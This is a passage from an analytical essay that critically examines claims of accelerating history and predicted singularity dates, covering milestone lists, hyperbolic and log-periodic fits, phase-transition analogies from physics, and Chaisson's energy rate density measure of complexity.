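| 8 | 1400 | Mongol empire, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines and cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
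| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber warns readers to be skeptical of his list. He explains that he was born in 1963 and would like to see Omega, so he may have noticed the patterns that suit his wishes and ignored others. The entry for 1400 shows how much freedom he had, since it stretches from the 13th-century Mongol conquests to the 16th-century Reformation.

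Schmidhuber suggests that lists of milestones may only reflect how people allocate memory. Individuals and societies might give equal space to successive periods that double in length towards the past, so the period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight. With one chapter for each period, α and k are both 2, and this k is within 3% of Korotayev's fitted constant. A memory rule that assumes no acceleration in history could therefore produce nearly the same equation. However, Schmidhuber has no measurements of memory to support the rule, and he still presents it as a question in his 2012 paper.

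The blogger who derived the proportionality illustrates how this kind of memory might work. A person living in 1600 would have listed as many world-changing events for the previous century as people today list for the 20th. People today reduce that earlier century to "the Reformation" but list radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet separately for the 20th.

Modis has the same worry. In his 2012 chapter, he kept a passage over the book editor's objection, saying that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Someone had just told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

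His 2025 study repeats the passage and offers two answers. The first is that a handful of supremely important events chosen from 700,000 years will probably remain important over time. The second is that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of the utmost importance. The second answer is stronger, but it applies only to the last five centuries of the curve, and six points are not many for an equation with three adjustable constants. It also deals only with forgotten events. Modis is confident that nobody has overlooked a recent milestone, because people recognised the Internet and AI immediately. His Facebook story shows the opposite risk, that people may see a milestone in something that later generations will ignore.

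### Many lists and independent lists

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, an early critic, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil's trends can predict anything or only connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book that the straight line on his graph "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He plots fifteen lists together, including those of Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differ in their events and dates, which makes the line thicker, but the trend remains clear.

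Combining fifteen lists answers the charge that Kurzweil hand-picked his events, but not the charge that all list makers favour the recent past, because it averages out only the errors in which the lists differ. Schmidhuber notes that Kurzweil's sources are all contemporary and presumably share a bias. The lists are also less independent than they look, since two are by Modis and at least ten of the others are among the sources from which he compiled his milestones.

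Modis's newer collection has a similar weakness. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, but most of the 128 events come from three lists in his earlier study, one of them partly his own, and from 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he edited. ChatGPT was trained on modern writing, so its milestones are unlikely to correct a bias of modern writers. Four scientists added one or two events each after seeing his list.

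Korotayev has a better reply, which is that Modis and Panov worked separately and shared no sources. This rules out copying but not a shared point of view. Both men were looking back from about the year 2000 and wanted at most a few dozen turning points to cover billions of years, so both could have chosen more events from the recent past because they knew it in more detail.

Korotayev cites the differences between the two lists as proof that they are independent, but these differences can support either side. If history had about two dozen objective turning points, two careful authors should have found mostly the same ones. Instead they chose different events with similar spacing, as one would expect if the spacing came from the authors. A defender of the pattern can reply that evolution contains thousands of important events, that these do become denser towards the present, and that each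 author drew a different sample from them. Testing that reply would require a count of all events above a fixed level of importance, which neither list provides.

None of this proves the acceleration is an illusion. The blogger who blamed list makers for the pattern still thought population growth was the main reason for the faster pace of recorded history, and population figures do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

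### A date that moves with the observer

Kurzweil's graph stops about 30 years before his book appeared. The journalist Kevin Drum extended its line in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that major inventions should by then have been coming about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a double-logarithmic graph cannot be extended, because its time axis measures years before the present and so cannot show future dates. He said he meant the graph only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

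Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called extending the graph's line "utterly invalid" and agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. But if the line cannot be extended, the graph gives no date for a singularity. His reply also leaves open whether the past acceleration is real.

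Kelly's claim about Franklin depends on which events Franklin would have listed. If he had used Modis's milestones up to the Industrial Revolution, the last interval would run from 1461 to 1775. With k = 2, the singular date is twice that interval after 1461, or 2089. Ending the list with modern physics gives 2025, with the transistor 2000, and with the Internet 2040. These dates are fairly stable, but their stability is weaker evidence for the hyperbola than it appears, because Modis chose even the earlier milestones from the viewpoint of 2000.

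A list written in an earlier century could look quite different. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who thinks of European printing in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the sequence would converge in about 1540. The historian could also have added other recent events, most of them now forgotten.

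In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) illustrate the same problem with world population. They credit the idea to *Doomsday*, the 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot that gave the date of 13 November 2026. They write that Charlemagne, with data up to 800 CE, would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have projected one only 30 years ahead.

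Taken literally, these figures put the singularity at about 1100 for a forecaster in Charlemagne's time and in the first half of the 19th century for one in Napoleon's. That is hard to believe for population, because the annual growth rate on a hyperbola is one divided by the number of years left. A singularity 30 years away would mean growth of 3.3% a year, and the world's population has never grown much faster than 2%. The figures make better sense as margins of error around a single date, 300 years for a forecast made in 800 and 30 years for one made in about 1800.

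If the pattern reflects a real hyperbola, there is one singular date, and forecasts should converge on it as data accumulate. If the pattern comes from memory, the predicted date will always be in the near future, whenever the forecast is made. Even for population, the predicted date has not stayed fixed. Bellina and colleagues obtained 2084 using figures up to 2020, by which time growth had long been slowing.

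They also refitted both milestone lists. They tied the curve to the rate in the last interval, which begins in 1950 in both lists, and fitted only the remaining constant. Their published date for Modis's list is 2058, but they counted his ages back from 2020, and he had counted from 2000. The table gives the corrected date.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Singular date, Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
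| Singular date, Bellina and colleagues | 2038 ± 18 | 2016 ± 3 |
| Constant k, Korotayev | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Constant k, Bellina and colleagues | 1.95 | 1.64 |
| Constant k, from length and span alone | 1.90 | 1.61 |

The refitted dates differ by 22 years, so the close agreement that impressed Korotayev depends on his fitting method. The refitted constants are within 3% of those for evenly spaced lists of the same length and span. Bellina and colleagues conclude that it is "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable singularity date.

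### What a fair test would need

Researchers should set the rules for choosing milestones before they calculate any intervals. The rules would have to define how important an event must be, which branches of life count and when to treat two events as one. Ideally, the people who apply the rules would not know what the list is for. Modis has a partial rule of this kind, which calls an event major if it appears at least twice in his sources. That leaves 56 of the 128 events, and these give almost the same forecasts as the full set. But counting mentions only measures how well modern authors remember an event.

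Old chronologies and encyclopedias would provide a better test of whether the pattern comes from memory. Researchers could apply one set of rules to world histories from 1700, 1800 and 1900 and fit a hyperbola to each. If the pattern comes from memory, each singular date should fall soon after the book's publication. If it comes from history, all three dates should be roughly the same, with wider margins of error for the earlier books.

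Random control lists would show how much of the fit comes from the method. A computer could scatter events at random on a logarithmic timeline, merge them by Modis's method and put them through Korotayev's procedure. If the artificial lists fitted as well as the real ones, the high R² would no longer count as evidence for a law. The computer could also scatter events evenly over calendar time. In 10 billion years, 27 such events would be nearly 400 million years apart on average and would not form a hyperbola. These controls cannot explain why events in the real lists become sparser further back in time.

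Forecasts are the clearest test, if someone decides in advance what counts as a milestone. Korotayev's equation puts the first milestone after the Internet in about 2012. A step-by-step version of the model by Bellina and colleagues gives 2045, or 2025 after the same 20-year correction. Modis had expected it around 2033, with AI as one candidate, and later decided that AI had arrived in 2023. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. With so many fields to choose from, someone will almost certainly be able to find a suitable event.

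## Phase transitions in physics and how far the analogy holds

Panov describes his biospheric revolutions as phase transitions, and Johansen and Sornette compare the singular date of world population to a critical point in physics. If the comparison held, it would help forecasters considerably. Physicists don't have to choose milestones to write down a law in which a quantity becomes infinite at the critical point, measure how a material behaves as it approaches that point, and find the same law in very different materials.

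### A crystal at its critical point

Triglycine sulphate is a ferroelectric, a crystal containing small electric dipoles (units with a positive and a negative end) that can line up. Above about 49 °C, heat keeps them disordered, with equal numbers pointing each way. Below that temperature, more point one way than the other, so the crystal has an electric polarisation even without an outside field. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter sets. Polarisation is the order parameter, which is zero on one side of the transition and grows from zero on the other. The critical point is the temperature T₀ at which this growth begins.

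Suppose an experimenter applies a weak electric field E just above T₀. Each dipole responds to the field and also to its neighbours, whose influence is proportional to the polarisation P. Heat works against both. In the simplest theory,

P = (c/T)(E + bP),

where b and c are constants of the material. Solving for P gives

P/E = c/(T − T₀), with T₀ = bc.

The ratio P/E is the crystal's response. It is ten times as strong at one degree above T₀ as at ten degrees, and a hundred times as strong at a tenth of a degree. At T₀ the formula gives infinity, because the dipoles reinforce one another enough to line up without any field. Below T₀ the response falls off again in proportion to 1/|T − T₀|. Physicists often plot the inverse of such a response, which falls in a straight line to zero at T₀. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) applies this kind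 of graph to world population.

Some phase transitions work differently. Ice melts by absorbing heat at a fixed temperature, and no response climbs towards infinity beforehand. A historian who calls a sudden upheaval a phase transition may have something like melting in mind, but the mathematics of singular dates resembles that of a critical point.

A critical exponent is the power that describes how a quantity rises or falls near T₀. The response above has an exponent of 1. In many magnets with a single preferred axis, the magnetisation below the critical temperature grows roughly as (T₀ − T)^0.33. The difference in density between liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide follows the same power near its critical point, although carbon dioxide and these magnets have almost nothing in common chemically.

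As a material nears its critical point, patches of matching order grow until they are far larger than the atoms, so the details of individual atoms average out. The number of dimensions, the number of directions in which the order can point, and the range of the forces still matter. Materials that share these three properties therefore have the same critical exponents.

Patches cannot grow larger than the sample, however, so in a finite crystal the response rises to a high, rounded peak instead of going to infinity. Larger samples have higher and narrower peaks, and physicists can check whether the peak changes with size as the theory requires.

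### When time takes the place of temperature

Ide and Sornette's *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* distinguishes the infinities that occur at a critical temperature T₀ from those that a growing system reaches by itself as time passes. The formulas look alike, with t* − t, the time left before the singularity, in place of T − T₀. But an experimenter can hold a crystal one degree above T₀ for a week, warm it up and repeat the measurement, while nobody can stop time just before t* or go back to measure again.

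The critical temperature T₀ is also the same for every pure crystal of triglycine sulphate, whereas the singularity time t* depends on the initial population. Under the hyperbolic law, a population that starts twice as large reaches infinity in half the time. The equation needs only one quantity that feeds its own growth, while a phase transition needs many interacting parts, so a good hyperbolic fit is no evidence that a phase transition is under way.

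Rupture is one physical process that approaches such a date. When part of a loaded material cracks, the rest has to carry more weight and cracks faster. *Seismic precursory patterns before a cliff collapse and critical-point phenomena* (2007) reports that seismic activity in a cliff rose as a power of the time left, from about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to 100 seconds before the collapse. The activity never became infinite, because the cliff fell. Similarly, *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) fits a finite-time singularity to the speed of a slope before it fails.

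These examples support part of the case for singular dates. An equation with an impossible infinity can describe a real acceleration and give a useful estimate of when it will end. But the equation does not describe what happens when a cliff or slope gives way. Researchers know that because they have seen it many times.

### Looking for a phase transition in history

Writers on the future often use "phase transition" without its meaning in physics. In *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*, the systems theorist Ahmed argues that energy, transport, food, materials and information are all going through phase transitions at once, which will end in either collapse or renewal. He defines a phase transition as "a fundamental reordering of the system under external pressures", which is broad enough that it would include most revolutions. In *A Finite-Time Technological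 Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) lets the level of AI become infinite and defends this as a way to model a phase transition. In his basic equation, a single quantity grows over time, so "phase transition" here means little more than a drastic change.

A stricter use of the analogy would need a control parameter other than time. For the origin of farming, that parameter might be population density. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, thousands of years apart, so archaeologists could check whether it began at similar densities. A control parameter for a whole list of milestones would have to apply to both bacteria and computer networks. Chaisson's measure of energy flow does, but it would also need a critical value at each transition.

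Order parameters are easier to find for single events. The share of food from farms was zero before agriculture and grew afterwards, and the share of energy from fossil fuels could serve as the order parameter for industrialisation. One is much harder to find for an entry such as "modern physics, radio and the car", and no single order parameter covers a list that runs from the first cells to the Internet.

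Korotayev obtained nearly equal exponents, 1.003 and 1.01, for two different lists, but even spacing on a logarithmic timeline is enough to produce an exponent of 1. The agreement between magnets and carbon dioxide is stronger evidence because researchers measured both directly, and the method of measurement would not by itself produce an exponent of 0.33.

### Critical slowing down

A system near a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. If x is the distance from the system's resting state and r its recovery rate, then

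dx/dt = −rx.

The disturbance loses about 63% of its size in time 1/r, which is two years when r is 0.5 per year and twenty years when r is 0.05 per year. At many tipping points, r falls to zero because the forces that restore the resting state weaken and then vanish. In a ferroelectric or a magnet, large patches of matching order take a long time to rearrange.

Researchers can look for slower recovery before a transition happens. When recovery is slow, the effects of random shocks build up, so measurements vary more widely and each one is closer to the one before. These signs are not always reliable. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) simulated communication networks that failed under a rising load. The two signs together gave warning of only 3 out of 12 collapses, while a machine-learning program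 trained on earlier collapses caught all 12. A sudden large shock can also cause a transition without any slowing beforehand.

Critical slowing down concerns how slowly one quantity returns to normal after a disturbance, which is different from the increasing pace of milestones. Measuring it requires frequent observations of that quantity, such as a region's population or grain prices, and a list of 27 dates doesn't include any.

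Hyperbolic growth has no resting state to return to. Suppose a population has 100 years left before its singular date and a disaster kills 10% of it. Under the hyperbolic law, the population never returns to its old curve but follows a new one, with a singular date about 11 years later. Slower recovery from disturbances could still be a useful warning for a particular society close to collapse, but it would not confirm the long-run hyperbolic curve.

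### Johansen and Sornette's forecast

Johansen and Sornette made the most detailed attempt to apply the physics of critical points to human history. They used estimates of world population and economic output for the past 2,000 years, the Dow Jones index of American shares, which others had extended back to 1790, and several other stock indices. They fitted a simple power law to the data, letting the fit determine the date of the singularity, and got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P 500. The data swung widely around these curves, and they suspected that the swings were part of the pattern.

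They therefore added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves that get shorter as the singular date approaches. For population the formula is

N = A + (t* − t)^β [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)].

The constants A, B and β describe the underlying curve, and C, ω and φ set the size, spacing and starting point of the waves. Each wave is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). For population, ω was about 6.3, which gives a factor of about 2.7. If one peak came 270 years before t*, the next two would come about 100 and 37 years before t*.

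This resembles Panov's sequence, whose acceleration factor is 2.67, but this factor is not universal. In a note added to their paper, Johansen and Sornette cite a study of 14 economic crises since the Neolithic, in which the intervals shrink by a factor of only 1.32 and the singularity falls in 2080 ± 30.

Including the waves cut the typical error of the population fit by almost three quarters and gave a best date of 2056. A more flexible version of the formula gave 2053 for the Dow. The paper's final estimate for population was 2052 ± 10, and it describes the agreement with the economic estimate as remarkable.

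They also offered a reason for the agreement. In their model, technology A and capital K help each other grow:

dA/dt = bA^θK^β and dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α.

Here a and b are constants, and the exponents measure how strongly each quantity contributes. If K is constant, technology reaches infinity only if θ is above 1. If both grow, θ + β only has to exceed 1, as it does when θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Both then become infinite on the same date, because each drives the other. Johansen and Sornette obtained a similar result with population in place of capital.

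This shows that linked quantities could share a singular date, but the fits provide weaker support. The exponent for population was about −1.9 without the waves and −1.4 with them. For the stock indices it was near −1, but those fits used the logarithm of the index rather than the index itself. The exponents therefore describe different kinds of growth and cannot count as a shared critical exponent.

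The date also depended on when the data ended. Johansen and Sornette repeated the population fit without some of the latest figures, always starting in year 0.

| Data up to | Singular date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Three decades of new data pushed the date back by 28 years, so it was almost as far away at the end as at the beginning. The ten-year margin excludes the 1970 result, which the authors considered an outlier. The date would be expected to recede like this if growth had begun to slow, as it did around 1970.

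Five versions of the fit to the Dow met Johansen and Sornette's criteria. The best put the singularity in 2053 and the second best in 2046, with errors that differed only in the fifth decimal place. The others gave 2067, 2009 and 2007. Johansen and Sornette extended the best curve and expected the index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to take values close to the singularity with a "hand-full of salt".

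The Dow closed at 50,935 on 1 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Its record up to mid-November was 54,349 (Morningstar, *DJIA Falls 0.36% to 52297.09*, 2026). The index has grown by just under 6% a year from about 11,000 at the start of 2000, while the forecast required more than 8%. The forecast curve was therefore about twice as high as the actual index 27 years before the date of its predicted singularity.

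Johansen and Sornette interpreted the date as a change of regime and suggested that it might bring a severe recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, or the settlement of other planets followed by a new acceleration.

They attributed the slowdown in population growth to the same rounding that occurs in finite crystals. They also compared it to a coin spinning on a table, whose rattle speeds up towards a finite-time singularity as the coin settles, until friction stops it. The slowdown began about 80 years before the predicted date, which is only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied.

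The power law depends on the ratio between times, not their difference, so four per cent is less close to the critical point than it sounds. From year 0 to 1970, the time left shrank from about 2,050 years to 80, a factor of 26. The seismic activity in the cliff followed its power law while the time left shrank by a factor of 100. Physicists can also test rounding by using larger crystals, but there is only one world population. Rounding would make the slowdown compatible with a critical point, but falling birth rates explain it more simply.

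### The dispute over log-periodic forecasts

Log-periodic forecasting began in the study of how materials rupture. *Predictability of catastrophic events* describes how researchers noticed log-periodic oscillations in sounds from the pressure tanks of the European Ariane rocket and then looked for them elsewhere. Most of the debate has been about stock markets, where there are enough crashes to test the method.

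In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2010) explain the theory behind the model, in which each trader is either optimistic or pessimistic and tends to copy a few others, much as a dipole lines up with its neighbours. The control parameter is K, the strength of imitation. As K approaches a critical value, small disturbances have ever larger effects, and at that value all the traders take the same side. This is a proper model of a phase transition. To get a date from it, the model's creators assumed that K rises smoothly with time until it reaches the critical value. Brée and Joseph point out that the creators did not justify this assumption.

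Laloux, Potters and colleagues, physicists who worked for an investment firm, made an early attack in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*. They objected to fitting seven or more adjustable parameters to noisy prices. They also disclosed that in May 1995 one of them had bought $1 million of options because a log-periodic analysis predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds by the end of the month. The crash did not happen, and only careful trading avoided a loss.

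Supporters could cite the fall in share prices in October 1997, which some of them had forecast. Laloux and colleagues found that the intervals between low points of the S&P 500 had shrunk from 403 days to 182, 97 and 44. But the same pattern required another low about 20 days later, and none came. They saw no reason to speak of a critical point when a series of shrinking intervals stops at the predicted crash.

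The economist Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, tested for log-periodic oscillations in prices in the years before the crash of October 1987. He used daily price changes because prices that merely wander can easily seem to follow a smooth curve. The oscillations were statistically significant from January 1980 to September 1987. They were not significant when he left out the last nine months, and a quarter of his simulated random walks produced oscillations at least as strong.

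Sornette and Johansen replied that this was like studying a critical point after throwing away the most relevant data. Feigenbaum answered that they were assuming a critical point existed, which was the very question in dispute. Sornette and Johansen had also scanned two decades of the Hong Kong market and found nine log-periodic episodes, eight of which preceded a fall of at least 5%. Feigenbaum noted that the market fell by 10% or more about every two and a half years anyway. In their longer rebuttal, *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen presented 20 major cases but admitted that the problem was "still in its infancy".

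Brée and Joseph later checked 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had values of β and ω within the ranges that supporters considered typical. The theory also requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble to compensate for the risk of a crash, yet many published curves slope downward in places. They did find, however, that the method could have predicted the market's large fall in the global downturn at the end of that period.

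Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, called the objection about falling curves "well taken and convincing", though they thought it might apply only to some types of bubble. They also narrowed the model's claim to bubbles that grow through imitation and other feedback within the market. Such bubbles preceded 25 of the 49 exceptional falls they had identified. They said the predicted date marks the end of the bubble, which need not be a crash. The revised claim is more plausible than a theory of all crashes, but it is harder to refute because a bubble can end in many ways.

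Jeevanige and colleagues show that a good fit is weak evidence of log-periodic oscillations. The log-periodic formula fitted an ordinary power law and an S-curve with an R² above 0.99, although neither contained any oscillations. When the data did contain them, the method found the critical time to within about six steps, 400 steps in advance. To tell the cases apart, the researchers require at least three full oscillations, a clear improvement over the plain power law on two measures, and a probability below 1 in 1,000 that noise would produce such regular oscillations.

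Johansen and Sornette's population fit covers about 3.6 waves and is much better than the power-law fit. But it uses only 18 data points, and by the standard formula, noise would produce waves this regular at least once in 75 tries. The fit therefore fails the last requirement, although Jeevanige and colleagues designed their limits for computer networks and advise adjusting them for other fields.

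Forecasts made in advance avoid much of this argument. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict the next eruption of an underwater volcano off Oregon. The formula had already fitted 109 landslides, eruptions and similar events, but only after they had happened. Since November 2025 the team has prepared forecasts roughly once a month and published a digital fingerprint of each, so that readers can detect any later change to the text when the team releases the forecasts after the eruption. The volcano erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015, so researchers should be able to repeat the test, which is not possible for a single change of regime in world history.

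## Energy flow as a common measure from galaxies to machines

Most writers on long-run acceleration count events, but Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, looked for a quantity that he could measure in galaxies, animals and machines. He chose energy, because every organised system needs a steady flow of it. Stars collapse when fusion stops, plants die without sunlight, and cities depend on deliveries of food and fuel. Other measures work less well. Chaisson (2014) noted in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* that counting genes would rank an apple, with about 57,000, above a human, with about 22,300.

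### Energy rate density

Total energy is a poor guide to complexity, since any star has far more of it than a flower. Chaisson therefore divides by mass. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram:

Φ = P/m,

where P is the energy flow per second and m the mass. His unit is the erg per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 10,000 of his units equal one watt per kilogram.

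The Sun emits about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram. A 65-kilogram adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, which is 2 watts per kilogram, or 20,000 ergs per second per gram. Gram for gram, a person therefore uses about 10,000 times as much energy per second as the Sun emits. The human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs 1.35 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 150,000 ergs per second per gram.

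The table lists some of Chaisson's other values in order of appearance. The figures for the Milky Way and the Sun are present-day values.

| System | When it appeared | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion years ago | 0.1 |
| Sun | 5 billion years ago | 2 |
| Conifers and related plants | 350 million years ago | 5,000 |
| Reptiles | 320 million years ago | 3,000 |
| Mammals | 200 million years ago | 40,000 |
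| Birds in flight | 125 million years ago | 90,000 |
| Maize, sugar cane and similar plants | 30 million years ago | 20,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 years ago | 30,000 |
| Farming societies | 10,000 years ago | 100,000 |
| Industrial societies | 200 years ago | 300,000 |
| Most developed countries | Today | 2 million |
| Boeing 747-400 | Today | 27 million |

Chaisson also finds that the value rises within many of these categories. The Sun's was about 1 when it was young and will reach about 100 when it is a red giant. Over five generations of American fighter jets, the value rose from 26 million to 82 million.

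Chaisson calls the overall curve exponential, but his figures for human societies show faster growth than that. Energy rate density grew by about 0.0004% a year between the hunter-gatherers and the first farmers, and by about 0.01% a year from then until industrialisation. Since then it has grown by about 0.3% a year based on today's world average of 500,000, or about 1% based on the most developed countries. Chaisson also plots societies and machines on double-logarithmic axes and reads the straight lines as exponential growth, which is the mistake Kurzweil made with his countdown graph. He does not fit an equation to the data or derive a date from it.

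### One singularity among many

Chaisson agrees that a technological singularity is near, but he uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone. He counts scores of them, including the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms, the Cambrian explosion and the birth of language. Machines now have higher energy rate densities than the societies that build them, and the machines' densities are rising faster. He regards this as the latest step in a very long rise in energy rate density.

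A forecast of a unique event needs some reason to set the 21st century apart, such as a singular date or a break in the curve, and Chaisson's data provide neither. His graph rises steeply at the present, but an exponential curve on linear axes seems to do so wherever the graph ends.

He also declines to say what will happen next, because chance plays a part in all evolution and his data are too imprecise to extrapolate. People might merge with machines, lose out to them or live alongside them. He thinks coexistence is quite possible, since galaxies did not disappear when stars formed, and plants and animals adapted to each other. These examples are selective, because he also says most complex systems in the history of the universe have been destroyed or died out.

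Eden calls Chaisson's theory a "powerful counterargument" to singularity hypotheses. It strongly challenges the idea that all of cosmic history leads up to one exceptional date. It is a weaker objection to Vinge's idea of a horizon, because people living through an event may be unable to foresee what comes after it, even if the event is ordinary on a cosmic scale. The origin of life was only one of Chaisson's many singularities, yet it changed the Earth permanently. Chaisson also stresses that energy rate density does not measure intelligence, so his curve cannot show whether superhuman minds are coming.

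### Whether energy flow measures complexity

An old-fashioned 60-watt light bulb weighs about 30 grams, which gives it an energy rate density of 20 million ergs per second per gram. That is close to Chaisson's figure for a jumbo jet and more than 100 times his figure for the human brain. The single-cylinder Daimler engine of 1899, at 220,000, also has a higher value than the brain, as do some microbes. By rough estimates, a bacterium that divides every half-hour uses several million ergs per second per gram.

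Chaisson accepts that machines can outscore brains. He is comfortable calling a jet a hundred times as complex as a thinking mammal, because aircraft fly and computers calculate at speeds no animal can match. This reasoning could justify the jet's high score, but not the light bulb's. He also argues that each kind of system has an optimal range of energy flow, and that too little energy starves it while too much destroys it. That would exclude explosions, but not a light bulb, which works steadily for hundreds of hours. He also offers no general way to find the optimal range in advance, and if a system's survival is the only evidence that it was within its range, the rule explains little.

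Dividing energy flow by mass gives small systems higher scores. Among mammals, energy use per gram falls roughly with the fourth root of body mass, so an animal 10,000 times lighter than another scores about ten times higher. A mouse scores twice as high as a person. Chaisson attributes the lower scores of large animals partly to their more specialised cells, which need less energy. But biologists often treat specialised cells as a sign of complexity, so in this case his measure falls as complexity increases.

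Efficiency causes the same problem in machines. Chaisson calculated values for one early computer and several that he had used himself.

| Computer | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 64,000 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 320,000 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 200,000 |
| MacBook laptop, about 2010 | 280,000 |

He says the laptop is about as capable as the early supercomputers, yet it has a lower energy rate density than the Cray. Engineers have spent decades getting more computation out of each joule, and energy rate density does not measure this improvement.

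The results also depend on what one counts as mass. For human society, Chaisson counts the weight of the people but not of their buildings, roads or vehicles, because he is interested in the energy that flows through the human network. He therefore includes the energy from the petrol that cars burn but not the mass of the cars. This makes the figure for society energy use per person divided by body weight. If he included infrastructure weighing 100 times as much as the people, the world average would fall from 500,000 to about 5,000, a quarter of the value for one human body.

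The young Earth had a value of about 10 while it was melting and separating into layers, but the value for its interior has since fallen by a factor of about 200 million, to 0.00000005. Chaisson therefore switches to the "climasphere", the parts of the atmosphere and ocean that sunlight keeps in motion, which he argues are the parts still evolving. The curve rises because of this switch, since the climasphere's value is roughly ten times that of the young Earth.

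The figures also depend on whether they are measured at rest or in use. A horse uses 8,000 ergs per second per gram at rest and 500,000 at full effort. Chaisson warns against mixing resting and active rates, but he measures machines only while they are running. His figure of about a million for a car assumes six hours of driving a day, and averaged over 24 hours it would be a quarter of that. It also assumes the car burns a million kilocalories of petrol a day, which is more than 100 litres. His figure of 27 million for the Boeing 747 seems to be a mistake, because the power and mass he gives, 110 megawatts and 180 tons, work out at about 6 million.

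Chaisson also applies energy rate density to human activities and finds that playing the violin takes 50,000 ergs per second per gram, cutting down a tree 80,000 and cycling 200,000. In a comment printed with the Chaisson chapter, Modis calls energy rate density the best attempt he has seen at a rigorous measure of complexity, but says nobody will believe that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures give a ratio of four, not ten, but that is also hard to believe. Chaisson left out violin playing when he repeated the comparison in 2014.

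He generally replies to such cases that nature is full of outliers and overlaps. He claims only a broad trend across major categories, and says no other measure covers all of them. The trend is clear between stars and living things, whose values differ by a factor of a thousand or more, but much less clear within life and technology, the part that matters for a forecast. Maize and sugar cane have the same value as the human body, and choosing a different mass or moment to measure can change a result by more than the difference between a farming society and an industrial one.

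Complexity may have no single measure. Nick Nielsen, writing in the Journal of Big History (2024), notes that Big History has no agreed definition or measure of complexity. He argues that if life and society are new kinds of complexity, each may need its own measure, but then nobody can say that complexity has risen from one to the next. He suggests copying astronomers, who measure short distances by one method and long ones by others, and link the methods where they overlap. Astronomers, however, know that all their methods measure distance. Nielsen has only sketched the idea and has not yet built such a scale.

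### John Smart's density thesis

The futurist John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argues that the most advanced systems in the universe develop ever faster because they keep moving "inward", using space, time, energy and matter (STEM) more densely and efficiently. He calls this STEM compression.

The process has two parts. In densification, important functions move into smaller and more concentrated systems. In dematerialization, information and simulation replace physical activity, as when an engineer tests a design on a computer instead of building it. Smart expects the trend to continue until advanced civilisations turn to "inner space" rather than spread across the galaxy. He offers this to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

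Computers are the best evidence for the thesis. ENIAC weighed about 27 tons and used about 150 kilowatts, while Chaisson's laptop weighed 2.2 kilograms, used about 60 watts and did far more. Miniaturisation speeds up computing because signals travel shorter distances between smaller parts, and engineers can fit more of those parts into the same space. The Acceleration Studies Foundation also says the technologies that improve fastest are those that shrink and become virtual fastest. It does not yet have a theory of why technologies improve at different rates, and is seeking funds to study the question.

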